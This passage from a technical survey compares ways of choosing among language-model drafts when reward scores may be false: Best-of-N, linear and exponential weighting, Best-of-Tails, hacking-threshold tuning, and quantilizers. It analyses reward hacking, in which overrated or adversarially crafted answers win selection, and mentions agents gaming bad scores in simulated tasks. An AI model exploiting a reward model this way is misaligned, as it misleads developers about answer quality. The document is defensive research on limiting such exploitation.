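In a finite set of candidates, the moving threshold makes matters worse. Take 15 honest candidates that score 0 and one with a false score Δ, and compute the threshold from these 16 scores. The rule picks the false candidate with probability

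$$\frac{1}{16} + \frac{15\,\Delta}{256\,\lambda} \quad \text{for } \Delta \le 16\lambda$$

and always picks it when Δ is larger. At λ = 1, the chance is 24% for a false score of 3, 65% for a score of 10 and 100% from 16 upward. Plain linear weights would give the false candidate a 42% chance at a score of 10 and would never reach 100%. The exact rule is more fragile because its threshold follows the mean score, which a single outlier can move anywhere. A large enough false score lifts the threshold above every honest candidate.

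InferenceTimePessimism itself fails in this situation because it requires that no score exceed R_max. With R_max = 1, λ = 0.1 and a score of 10 among 16 candidates, the threshold rises to 8.4. The largest permitted weight M is then negative, so the acceptance probabilities are no longer valid.

A developer can cap the influence of high scores by clipping them before computing the weights. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a procedure that does this with two reward models, one for quality and one for safety. The procedure discards candidates whose safety score is too low, and declines to answer if none remain. It then clips the remaining candidates' quality scores to a fixed range before computing the threshold and the linear weights. In the example with 16 candidates, clipping the scores at 2 would limit the false candidate's chance of selection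 to 18% at λ = 1, however extreme its original score. Clipping the quality scores doesn't protect against false safety scores, because an unsafe answer with a high enough safety score still passes the safety check.

Dividing all scores by the highest one in the set is a poor substitute for a fixed ceiling. A false score of a million becomes 1, but the other scores shrink to almost 0, so the differences between them barely affect the choice. At λ = 0.1, the rule would pick the candidate with the false score about 65% of the time and otherwise choose nearly at random.

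### Small average errors and arbitrary errors

The guarantee for the linear rule assumes that the average squared error is small, while the contamination model of robust statistics allows a few scores to be wrong by any amount. Keeping the average squared error small requires larger errors to be rarer. If δ is 0.01 and only one kind of error occurs, the limits on how common it can be are as follows.

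| Size of the error | Largest possible share of drafts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

Under the contamination model, an error of 1,000 could be as common as an error of 0.1. With a known ceiling of 1, the two assumptions are compatible, because if a share p of the drafts have wrong scores, those scores add at most p to the average squared error. If one score in 10,000 is arbitrarily wrong and the rest are exact, δ is at most 0.01 and the guarantee applies. Without a ceiling, an adversary can make δ arbitrarily large by corrupting the score of even one draft in a million.

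The assumption of a small squared error does provide some protection when scores are unbounded. The proof of the guarantee rests on the inequality

$$\text{average error under } \pi \;\le\; \delta \sqrt{1 + 2\, D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

which holds for errors of any shape if δ is finite. A similar inequality prevents the cheap failure that Kwa and colleagues found with the KL penalty. If scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, reaching an average of 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 50, even when the tail is heavy. A linear rule can therefore have unbounded influence and still contain heavy-tailed errors on average, as long as their variance is finite.

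This protection covers only answers that the reference model drafts, because δ is an average over those drafts. If one of the 16 candidates comes from another source, the reward model can overrate it by any amount, even if the model's average error is tiny.

Sriraman and Block question the squared error for another reason. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the squared error but doesn't change which draft Best-of-N chooses. They also argue that the case for the chi-squared divergence follows directly from using squared error. They instead count how often the scores and the true quality disagree about which of two drafts is better, so a false score of 10 counts the same as a false score of a million if both beat the same drafts. They find that under this measure, when the goal is to win such comparisons as often as possible, tuned Best-of-N is close to optimal and the linear rule can do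 much worse.

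## Can the strength of selection be fitted to the reward model?

A developer who knew how far to trust the reward model's scores could choose a selection rule to match, since exponential weights can lose quality when the model is poor and linear weights give up gains when it is good. Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues' method, uses only the scores to estimate this for each question. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead tune the rule on a sample of answers whose true quality has been measured. Measuring quality takes more work but gives better evidence, because nobody can tell from the scores alone whether they are right. Both approaches can miss errors that are rare in the data they use.

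### Between exponential and linear weights

The KL penalty leads to exponential weights and the chi-squared penalty to linear ones. The Tsallis divergence connects the two penalties. In the form that Hsu and colleagues use in their proof, it is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \left( \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right)^{\alpha} - 1 \right)$$

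As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals the chi-squared divergence as defined earlier, including the factor of ½ that some definitions omit. Maximizing the average score minus λ times this penalty leads to the family of weights from the 16-candidate example, with the same α. The exact solution also shifts all scores by a constant, like the threshold of the linear rule, but Best-of-Tails omits this shift.

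The table shows how much more weight a score of 1 gets than a score of 0 when λ is 0.1.

| α | Weight of a score of 1 relative to a score of 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 |
| 1.25 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 36 |
| 2 (linear) | 11 |

The first small step away from exponential weights accounts for most of the reduction in how far a single score can dominate. A rule halfway between exponential and linear weights is already much closer to the linear rule in this respect.

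### Estimating the tail for each question

Best-of-Tails requires scores between 0 and 1 and looks at how far the highest ones are from 1. It models the chance that an answer's score r lies within a distance u of this ceiling as

$$\Pr(1 - r \le u) = u^{1/\kappa}$$

When the tail index κ is 1, the scores are spread evenly, so 10% of answers score above 0.9. That share rises to 79% at κ = 10 and falls to 1 in 10 billion at κ = 0.1.

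Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. For unbounded scores, the term instead means that extreme scores are rare but can be enormous. If a question is so easy that nearly every answer deserves 0.95 or more, its scores have a heavy tail in the sense of Best-of-Tails even when all the answers are correct.

The program estimates κ with the Hill estimator, a standard method from 1975. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest, so that r₍₁₎ is the top score, and compares the top K with the next one:

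$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}$$

In the experiments K was the square root of N. The estimate then sets α:

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

When the estimate equals the pivot κ₀, α is 1.5. Larger estimates move the rule toward linear weights and smaller ones toward exponential weights. The researchers set κ₀ to the median estimate across all prompts in a test.

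Suppose that four of nine candidates score 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40, and the other five each score 0.30. K is 3, so the estimate uses the top four scores, whose distances from the ceiling are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60. The three logarithms, log(0.60/0.40), log(0.60/0.45) and log(0.60/0.50), average 0.29. With κ₀ = 0.3, α is 1.49. At λ = 0.1, the rule picks the top candidate 19% of the time, while exponential weights pick it 42% of the time and linear weights 16%.

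### Does a heavy tail call for linear weights?

The argument for this formula uses an upper bound on regret. Apart from a term for the limited number of drafts, the part of the bound that depends on the selection rule equals the typical scoring error δ times a distortion factor, minus the gain in average score. The distortion factor measures how unevenly the rule weights the reference model's answers, and is 1 if all weights are equal.

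For heavy tails, Hsu and colleagues approximate this factor as 1 + 1/(4λ²κ) for exponential weights and 1 + 1/(4(λ+1)²κ) for linear ones. They recommend linear weights because only the exponential factor grows without bound as λ approaches zero. For light tails, they find the same distortion under both rules but a larger gain from exponential weights, by an amount of order κ³/λ², so they recommend exponential weights when high scores are rare.

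The approximations fail at the small values of λ where the choice of rule matters most. With κ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the approximate factor for exponential weights is 3.5, but integrating over the assumed distribution of scores gives 1.11. The table shows exact results for λ = 0.1.

| | Gain in score, exponential | Gain in score, linear | Distortion, exponential | Distortion, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
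| Heavy tail (κ = 10) | 0.081 | 0.039 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Light tail (κ = 0.1) | 0.140 | 0.036 | 3.02 | 1.09 |

Exponential weights distort more under the light tail, where a high score is rare and so gets most of the weight. Under the heavy tail, almost every answer is near the ceiling, so no rule can favor a few of them by much. If δ is 0.1, the bound favors exponential weights under the heavy tail and linear weights under the light one, which is the opposite of what Best-of-Tails does. If δ is 0.01, these two terms favor exponential weights in both cases.

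The comparison therefore depends at least as much on the size of the errors as on the tail, and Best-of-Tails does not estimate the errors. The theory gives little support for fitting α to the tail in this direction, although an upper bound cannot show which rule works better in practice.

### How false scores move the estimate

The tail estimate is computed from the same scores that may be false, so it also needs to be robust to outliers. The Hill estimator is an average of logarithms, so a single extreme score can change it without limit. If a score is already among the top K, halving its distance from the ceiling of 1 adds (log 2)/K, or about 0.69/K, to the estimate. This effect grows only logarithmically as the score approaches the ceiling, but a score of exactly 1 makes the estimate infinite.

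This fragility is useful when one score is false, because a higher estimate can only move α toward 2, where selection is most cautious. The table uses the same nine candidates as before, with one of the scores of 0.30 replaced by a false high score.

| False score | Tail estimate | α | Chance of choosing it, Best-of-Tails | Exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 1.53 | 22% | 66% | 17% |
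| 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.68 | 24% | 90% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 23% | 96% | 21% |
| 0.9999 | 2.95 | 1.91 | 22% | 96% | 21% |

The false candidate's chance of being selected under Best-of-Tails peaks at a score of around 0.9 and then falls slightly. The rule is therefore weakly redescending in this example, although it never discounts an extreme score entirely. An accurate score of 0.99 would have the same effect, so a single excellent answer among mediocre ones also weakens the selection.

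With more candidates, one false score has less effect on the estimate. At N = 1,024, K is 32. If the other top scores are near 0.5, a false score of 0.99 raises the estimate by only about 0.12, so the rule stays about as aggressive as it was.

Several similar false scores can do the opposite and make the rule more aggressive. If the top K + 1 scores are equal, every logarithm is zero, so the estimate is zero and the weights become exponential. Suppose 32 of 1,024 candidates are overrated answers that score 0.9, and the rest score 0.5. With κ₀ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, α is 1.84 and the rule returns an overrated answer 6% of the time. Adding a 33rd overrated answer lowers α to 1 and raises that chance to 65%, compared with 5% under linear weights.

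Real scores seldom tie exactly, so the change would be less abrupt. But a reward model that overrates one style of answer could produce such a cluster. The number of equal scores needed is √N + 1, which is 31% of the candidates when N is 16 but only 3% when N is 1,024.

The estimate is also noisy with few candidates, and Hsu and colleagues warn of high variance below about 50. Its standard error is roughly κ/√K, which is 50% of κ with 16 candidates, 38% with 49 and 18% with 1,024. If the true index equals κ₀, α should be 1.5, but with 16 candidates, an estimate that is off by one standard error gives an α of 1.33 or 1.60. At λ = 0.1, this changes the highest possible weight from 36 to 81 or 26, respectively.

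### Experiments with Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three reference models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B) and four reward models. The tasks with checkable answers were the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. For each prompt in these three tasks, they generated 4,096 answers and drew random subsets of 1 to 1,024, averaging over ten trials. The fourth task was AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 general instructions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters answered them, and another reward model graded the answers in place of people.

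Best-of-Tails generally avoided the late decline of Best-of-N and reached higher true quality than the linear rule. It did better than all the other rules with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model on MATH. It only matched Best-of-N with Llama-3-3B and the Llama reward model on MMLU, and it ended up close to the linear rule with Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma reward model on GSM8K.

The results appear as curves, without a table of accuracies or standard errors, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the advantage is. The comparison also included only Best-of-N, exponential weights and linear weights. A rule with α fixed at 1.5 for every question might have done just as well, because it also limits the highest weights without being as flat as the linear rule. The experiments therefore support intermediate weights but do not show that estimating the tail for each question helps.

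The method also has its own settings to tune. In a test on GSM8K with 1,024 candidates, the researchers varied κ₀ from 0.001 to 5. The rule behaved like linear weighting when κ₀ was low and like exponential weighting when it was high, and an intermediate value gave the best accuracy. λ also mattered, since all three weighting rules became nearly the same when it was large.

### The hacking threshold

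Khalaf and colleagues start from true quality instead of the shape of the scores. They define the hacking threshold as the strength of selection beyond which true quality falls even though the score and the divergence from the reference model keep rising. For Best-of-N, the strength of selection is the number of candidates.

Their illustration replaces each score with its percentile rank u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and makes true quality proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Quality then rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. If the best candidates have a quality of 1, a single candidate averages 0.19. The average under best-of-N peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, then falls to 0.32 with 80 and 0.03 with 1,000. The hacking threshold is therefore about 12.5 candidates.

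According to a theorem that the paper titles "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", average true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can therefore improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily. Despite the title, only the second pattern is hacking. It occurs when true quality rises with the score at the bottom of the range and falls with it at the top.

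The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose that true quality at position u is u − u⁵ + ½u⁵⁰, which satisfies all of its conditions. Best-of-N then has an average quality of

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{N+5} + \frac{N}{2(N+50)}$$

The true quality of the selected response rises from 0.34 with one candidate to 0.40 with three, falls to 0.29 with 23, and climbs again to 0.48 with 1,000. It changes direction twice even though quality rises with the score at both ends of the score range, a condition that the paper says guarantees steady improvement. The paper's conclusion does hold for Best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. A developer who cannot assume this should check a wide range of N, since the first peak may not be the highest.

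### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-N can only be adjusted by whole candidates, and going from one candidate to two is a large step. Soft Best-of-N allows finer control but has two settings, the number of candidates and the temperature. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 candidates, and returns the one with the highest score. Because μ can be any positive number, a developer can vary the strength of selection continuously with a single setting.

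The rule multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by

$$(1 + \mu u)\, e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

Best-of-Poisson closely matches the ideal exponential rule applied to positions instead of raw scores. For the same average position, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 higher than the ideal rule's. The match does not extend to exponential weights on raw scores, where one extreme value can dominate.

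The factor at the top of the range is 1 + μ, the average number of candidates. Best-of-Poisson therefore has the same density-ratio cap as Best-of-N with that many candidates, so it gives no extra protection against false high scores. If 1% of drafts have false scores above all the others, Best-of-Poisson returns one of them almost exactly as often as Best-of-N does.

### Tuning with a sample of true quality

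To find the hacking threshold, Khalaf and colleagues use a procedure called HedgeTune. It takes a set of answers with both their scores and their true quality, converts the scores to positions, and looks for the strength at which stronger selection stops helping. If q(u) is the true quality at position u, the condition for Best-of-N is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N \log u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

In the example with u¹²(1 − u), the solution is the square root of 156, or about 12.5. For soft Best-of-N, the condition is that score and true quality are no longer correlated among the answers the rule tends to choose. Lowering the temperature helps as long as higher scores still go with better answers in that group.

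Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration that needs only a small set of such pairs. The quality ratings can come from a language model used as a judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute to run on every candidate. Errors in the ratings would carry over into the calibration, so a judge that accepts empty answers would lead the developer to tune toward the wrong target.

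In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They set each summary's score equal to its true quality, except among the best summaries, where they reversed the order of the scores. When they reversed only the best 5%, soft Best-of-N with a tuned temperature did about 10% better than Best-of-N once both had roughly 50 or more candidates to choose from.

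A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each and small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. An established reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality, and in half of the training sets a quarter of the labels were wrong. Reward hacking was worse with wrong labels and with less training data. In those cases, tuned soft Best-of-N reached about the same peak quality as Best-of-N and then stayed nearly flat as candidates were added. With some reward models, any selection made the answers worse, so the best setting was to pick at random. Quality also sometimes fell or stagnated at first and improved only with many candidates. The researchers later reported that tuning reduced reward hacking on the question sets MMLU-Pro and GPQA, even with reward models of eight billion parameters.

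A small sample is unlikely to reveal rare errors. Lyu and colleagues found that 1 in 9,200 drafts was worthless. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 rated answers has a 90% chance of containing no worthless ones. The tuning procedure could then recommend sets of 1,000 candidates, one in ten of which would contain a worthless answer. A sample of the reference model's own drafts also provides no information about answers that an outsider writes to deceive the reward model.

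### What each method needs in advance

Best-of-Tails needs a ceiling (the highest possible score), a value for λ, and enough earlier prompts to set κ₀. If a developer used the highest score in each set as the ceiling, the top distance would always be zero and the rule would always be linear. In principle, none of this requires quality ratings, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ₀ and K need validation, which usually means measuring true quality. InferenceTimePessimism also needs a ceiling and a value for λ, which in theory depends on the reward model's error.

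HedgeTune needs no ceiling because it uses only the order of the scores, but it requires quality ratings. It also chooses one setting for all questions, although the best number of candidates may be 4 for one question and 1,000 for another. Best-of-Tails can vary its rule between such questions, but it cannot identify which of them the reward model scores inaccurately.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models with the reference model and uses a sample of rated answers to tune how much each contributes according to its reliability. The tuned combination kept improving with more candidates and outperformed Best-of-N with various reward models. Such a combination helps less when the reward models make the same mistakes.

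The simplest option for a developer with a set of rated answers is to try several values of N and keep the best. Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary search like this can also find a good setting.

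## What do caps on influence protect, and what do they cost?

A developer who can't find out how reliable the scores are can still limit how much any one score affects the selection. The limit can apply to an answer's score, its weight, or its final probability of being picked. Only a cap on the probability always keeps the chance of picking a falsely scored answer within a small multiple of the share of such answers in the pool. Among rules with the same probability cap, picking at random from the top-scoring fraction gives the highest average score. With 16 accurately scored answers, capping each one's probability at 25% loses about a third of the gain from Best-of-N.

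### Three places for a cap

A cap on the score, which developers also use for rewards in training, replaces every score above a limit c with c. If the weight rises with the score and the temperature stays fixed, this is the same as capping the weight at w(c). Lowering the temperature does not change a cap on the weight, but it can raise the weight that a capped score receives. For example, with scores capped at 2, an exponential rule gives the highest score 7.4 times the weight of a score of 0 at a temperature of 1, but 485 million times the weight at 0.1.

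Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate and uses no weights, so a cap on the score only creates ties at the top. With a cap of 2, a candidate with a false score of 10 ties with every honest candidate that scores above 2, and wins outright if there are none. If the scores of the other 15 candidates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the falsely scored candidate wins outright 71% of the time.

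A cap on the weight protects least when the honest weights are small, as the 16-candidate example showed for a hard question. As the average honest weight approaches zero, the rule can select overrated answers almost every time, however low the cap is.

A density-ratio cap limits the outcome directly. If a share ε of the drafts have false scores and no answer can become more than M times as likely as under the reference model, then adding up the probabilities of all overrated answers gives

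$$\sum_{\text{overrated } y} \pi(y) \;\le\; M \sum_{\text{overrated } y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = M\varepsilon$$

This bound does not depend on the honest scores. The table compares the two caps when 1% of the drafts have false scores and the number of drafts is unlimited.

| Average honest weight | Overrated share, weights capped at 4 | Overrated share, density ratio capped at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 3.9% | up to 4% |
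| 0.05 | up to 45% | up to 4% |
| 0.001 | up to 98% | up to 4% |

A program can add this cap to any weighting rule. It computes each candidate's chance of being picked as usual, lowers any chance above M/N to M/N, and shares the excess among the other candidates in proportion to their weights. It repeats this if the extra share pushes another candidate over the cap. With 16 candidates and M = 4, no candidate can have more than a 25% chance. In the example with one false score of 10 and 15 honest scores of 0, exponential weights would then pick the false candidate 25% of the time instead of 99.9%, and each honest candidate 5% of the time. These capped chances would be the same if the honest candidates all scored −3.

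The guarantee gives no protection once Mε reaches 1. With M = 4, if a quarter of the drafts have false scores, those drafts can be selected every time. The guarantee also doesn't cover an answer that an outsider adds to the set, because the reference model might never write that answer. Each candidate's chance of being selected is still at most M/N.

### Caps that an outlier can move

Developers may want to compute a cap from the scores instead of fixing it in advance. A common choice is the mean plus three standard deviations, but a high outlier raises both quantities and therefore raises the cap meant to limit it. With 15 honest scores of 0 and one false score Δ, the mean is Δ/16 and the sample standard deviation is Δ/4, so the cap is about 0.81Δ. This reduces a false score of 10 only to about 8.1, and a false score of a million to about 812,500.

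A cap set three standard deviations above the mean never changes a score when there are ten or fewer candidates. In a set of n scores, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.85 for n = 10. With more candidates, two false scores can still raise the cap enough that neither is reduced. If two of 16 candidates have the false score Δ and the rest score 0, the cap is 1.15Δ.

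The median and the median distance from it avoid this problem as long as fewer than half of the scores are false. A cap based on ranks also avoids it, because ranking doesn't require an estimate of the scores' spread.

### Quantilizers

The best-known rule with a density-ratio cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. It comes from research on how to keep powerful AI systems from pursuing a badly specified goal too hard. MIRI's *New paper* gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for crashing the market. A quantilizer instead ranks possible actions by their expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take. For language models, the actions are answers, the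 usefulness is the score, and the trusted distribution is the reference model.

Within the top fraction, a quantilizer makes every answer 1/q times as likely as before, and it never returns the rest. Suppose that answers have some hidden cost c(y), which is never negative and which the score ignores. Then

$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, c(y)$$

A random pick from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of a single draft, and a pick from the top 1% at most 100 times. This holds whatever the cost is and whichever answers carry it. Conversely, any rule that satisfies this bound for every possible cost must cap the density ratio at 1/q. If it made one answer more than 1/q times as likely as it is in a single draft, a cost that fell only on that answer would break the bound.

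Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap does better by the score. Let τ be the score at the edge of the top fraction, let t_q(y) be the quantilizer's ratio π_q(y)/π_ref(y), and let t(y) be the ratio of any other rule that stays within the cap. Both ratios average 1 under the reference model, so subtracting τ from every score does not affect the difference between the two rules' average scores:

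$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\, r(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(t_q(y) - t(y)\big)\big(r(y) - \tau\big)$$

Above τ, t_q = 1/q ≥ t and r − τ is positive. Below τ, t_q = 0 ≤ t and r − τ is negative. No term on the right is negative, so the quantilizer's average score is at least as high as the other rule's. The same proof works for any increasing function of the score, including the percentile.

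*Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) derives the same rule from different assumptions. It assumes that the score does not overestimate quality by much on average over the trusted distribution, and that an adversary may otherwise choose the errors. The rule with the best guaranteed quality is then a quantilizer for some q, or taking no action if that guarantee is negative.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a version with a fixed threshold. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is at least δ. If 200 of 1,000 states pass the threshold and five of those have a corrupted reward, the agent ends up in a corrupted state 2.5% of the time. If only five honest states pass along with the five corrupted ones, it ends up in a corrupted state half the time. A fixed threshold therefore has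 the same weakness as a fixed cap on the weight, and a threshold based on ranks avoids it.

### The price when scores are honest

The table shows how much picking at random from the top k of 16 drafts lowers quality when every score is accurate. The scores follow a bell curve, and the averages are in standard deviations above the mean. The last column instead assumes that 1% of drafts have false scores higher than every accurate score.

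| Random pick from | Density-ratio cap | Average score, all honest | Chance of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one (Best-of-N) | 16 | 1.77 | 15% |
| Top two | 8 | 1.53 | 8% |
| Top four | 4 | 1.20 | 4% |
| Top eight | 2 | 0.76 | 2% |
| All 16 | 1 | 0 | 1% |

Going from Best-of-N to the top four reduces the gain by 0.57 standard deviations, or 32%. If the scores contain ordinary noise, the gain in true quality shrinks by the same factor under every rule, so the loss is still 32%.

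Drawing fewer candidates gives the same protection but a lower average. Best-of-4 caps the density ratio at 4 and averages 1.03, while a random pick from the top quarter of unlimited drafts has the same cap and averages 1.27, the highest average possible under that cap. Exponential weights with the same KL divergence from the reference model as the top-quarter pick would average 1.67, the highest possible for that divergence, but they don't cap the density ratio.

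Suppose there are 16 drafts and honest scores equal true quality. If 1% of drafts are overrated, capping influence by picking from the top four beats Best-of-N only when the overrated answers are more than about 3.1 standard deviations worse than an average draft. At a rate of 0.1%, they have to be about 45 standard deviations worse. At 5%, the top-four rule wins even if overrated answers are as good as an average draft, because Best-of-N returns one of them 56% of the time. The cap therefore helps here if overrated answers are frequent or disastrous, but not if they are rare and mediocre.

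### Objections to quantilizers

The first difficulty is choosing q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on how an AI system could reason about a world that contains it, shows that if the score overestimates quality by at most c on average over the trusted distribution, it overestimates the quality of a quantilizer's choices by at most c/q on average. A developer who can accept an average overestimate of r should set q to c/r. With c = 0.01 and r = 0.1, q is 10%. But the essay also raises the question of how to estimate c or choose r, and warns that a smaller q seems to improve results until the rule fails, possibly without notice.

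The failure can be abrupt. If 1% of drafts are overrated and outscore all others, a pick from the top 10% returns one of them 10% of the time, a pick from the top 2% half the time, and a pick from the top 1% every time. Rated samples help developers find where the failure sets in, as with the hacking threshold of Khalaf and colleagues, unless the errors are too rare to show up in the sample. Unlike Best-of-N, a quantilizer keeps its cap when the developer draws more candidates.

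The formula can also be too pessimistic. A developer who knows the typical (root-mean-square) error δ can bound the average overestimate by δ/√q. With δ = 0.01 and q = 1%, this bound is 0.1, while the formula with c = 0.01 allows an overestimate of 1.

A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested picking from the 85th to the 95th percentile, since the highest scores are the least trustworthy. This rule is redescending and has the same density-ratio cap as the top 10%. If 1% of drafts are overrated and all of them score at the very top, the rule never picks them. With accurate, normally distributed scores, its picks average 1.30 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.76 for the top 10%. Someone who knows the rule can still aim a false score at that band. The reply to the suggestion was that the lower band would usually contain bad actions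 too.

Another objection is that a bound of 10 times the harm of a single draft from the trusted distribution is reassuring only if a single draft is safe. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. For language models, the developer often has a usable reference in a model they would be willing to deploy without selection. But if that model already writes a dangerous answer once in 100 drafts, no choice of q will make the guarantee reassuring.

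The same LessWrong reader wondered if a clever system could fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action. It could not, provided that the drafts come from the trusted model, because the protection depends on how often that model produces the dangerous kind of action overall, and splitting the action into a thousand versions does not change that. The protection would disappear if the system being restrained could write the list itself.

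Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what the guarantee assumes about everything the score leaves out. He wrote true performance as the score plus an unseen reward, and assumed that the unseen reward averages at least −k over human demonstrations. If it can never exceed c for any action, a quantilizer's average performance is at least

$$\text{average score} - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

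and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the unseen reward can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes either from imitating the demonstrations or from taking the highest score. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Unseen benefits matter because they can cancel out unseen harms in an average. Suppose half of all drafts have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average is 0, so the reference model looks harmless, but a pick from the top half could still return only harmful drafts, for an average of −100. Bounding the average overestimate alone, without letting underestimates offset it, avoids this problem. In the example that average is 50, and dividing it by q = ½ correctly gives a possible loss of 100. Measuring the average overestimate requires rated answers, so the difficulty with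 rare errors applies here too.

Two further objections apply more to agents than to choosing among drafts. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other systems that also quantilize. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely hand a task to a maximizer if the trusted distribution rarely does. The second objection, from Taylor, is that quantilizers do badly over repeated decisions, where the caps can multiply. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the rule to sequences of actions.

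A quantilizer is easy to build for a language model, although LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, still describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests estimating the cutoff score from a sample of drafts, then drawing more until one scores above it. For the top quarter, this takes four further drafts on average. Another commenter agreed that it should not be hard, but expected the results to be too weak to be useful.

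### Carey's experiments

Carey also ran what appear to be the first substantial tests of quantilizers, on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to move forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can collect points endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and Carey's measure of true performance included a penalty for doing this.

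The quantilizers were small neural networks that learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of recorded human games. The three tasks had 901, 3,835 and 380 recordings respectively. Carey compared the quantilizers with networks that imitated all the recordings and with reinforcement learning agents trained on the score. In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agents scored high but did badly at the real goal, and the quantilizers did better at it.

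Quantilizers had mixed results compared with plain imitation. Learning from the top 1% of recordings helped substantially in the robot task, but using larger fractions made little difference. In the driving and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee and so, in theory, the one where they should have done best. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad score, but give little reason to prefer it to using no score at all. They also used small networks to copy human play, which introduces errors that picking randomly among a language model's drafts does not.

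### Best-of-N with a capped density ratio

Sriraman and Block arrived at the same rule in 2026 by changing the penalty for straying from the reference model, without citing Taylor. Their penalty, the E_M-divergence, counts only the part of each probability ratio that exceeds M:

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M\right)$$

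It is zero for any rule that stays within a density-ratio cap of M. For Best-of-N with 16 candidates and M = 4 it is 0.42, which means that 42% of the probability would have to move elsewhere to satisfy the cap. For scores between 0 and R_max, their rule maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - R_{\max}\, \mathcal{E}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This penalty has the same effect as a hard cap. If a rule exceeds the cap for some answer, moving a little probability from that answer to one below the cap reduces the penalty by R_max times the amount moved and lowers the average score by at most as much. A rule therefore never gains anything by exceeding the cap, and by Taylor's argument the solution is to pick at random from the top 1/M of the reference model's drafts, ranked by score.

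In practice, the program draws N candidates, breaks ties at random, and picks uniformly among the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 100, this is Best-of-N for up to 100 candidates and a random pick from the top ten for 1,000. Unlike the linear rule of Huang and colleagues, it needs no estimated threshold or rejection sampling.

Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a fresh draft from the reference model, with ties counting as half. If the scores rank every answer correctly, a pick from the top k of N candidates has a win rate of

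$$1 - \frac{k+1}{2(N+1)}$$

That is 94% for Best-of-N with 16 candidates and 85% for a pick from the top four.

Their theorem compares the rule with any better model π*. Let ε_pw be the rate at which the scores and the true quality disagree about which of two drafts is better, with half a point for a tie on one side only. The shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

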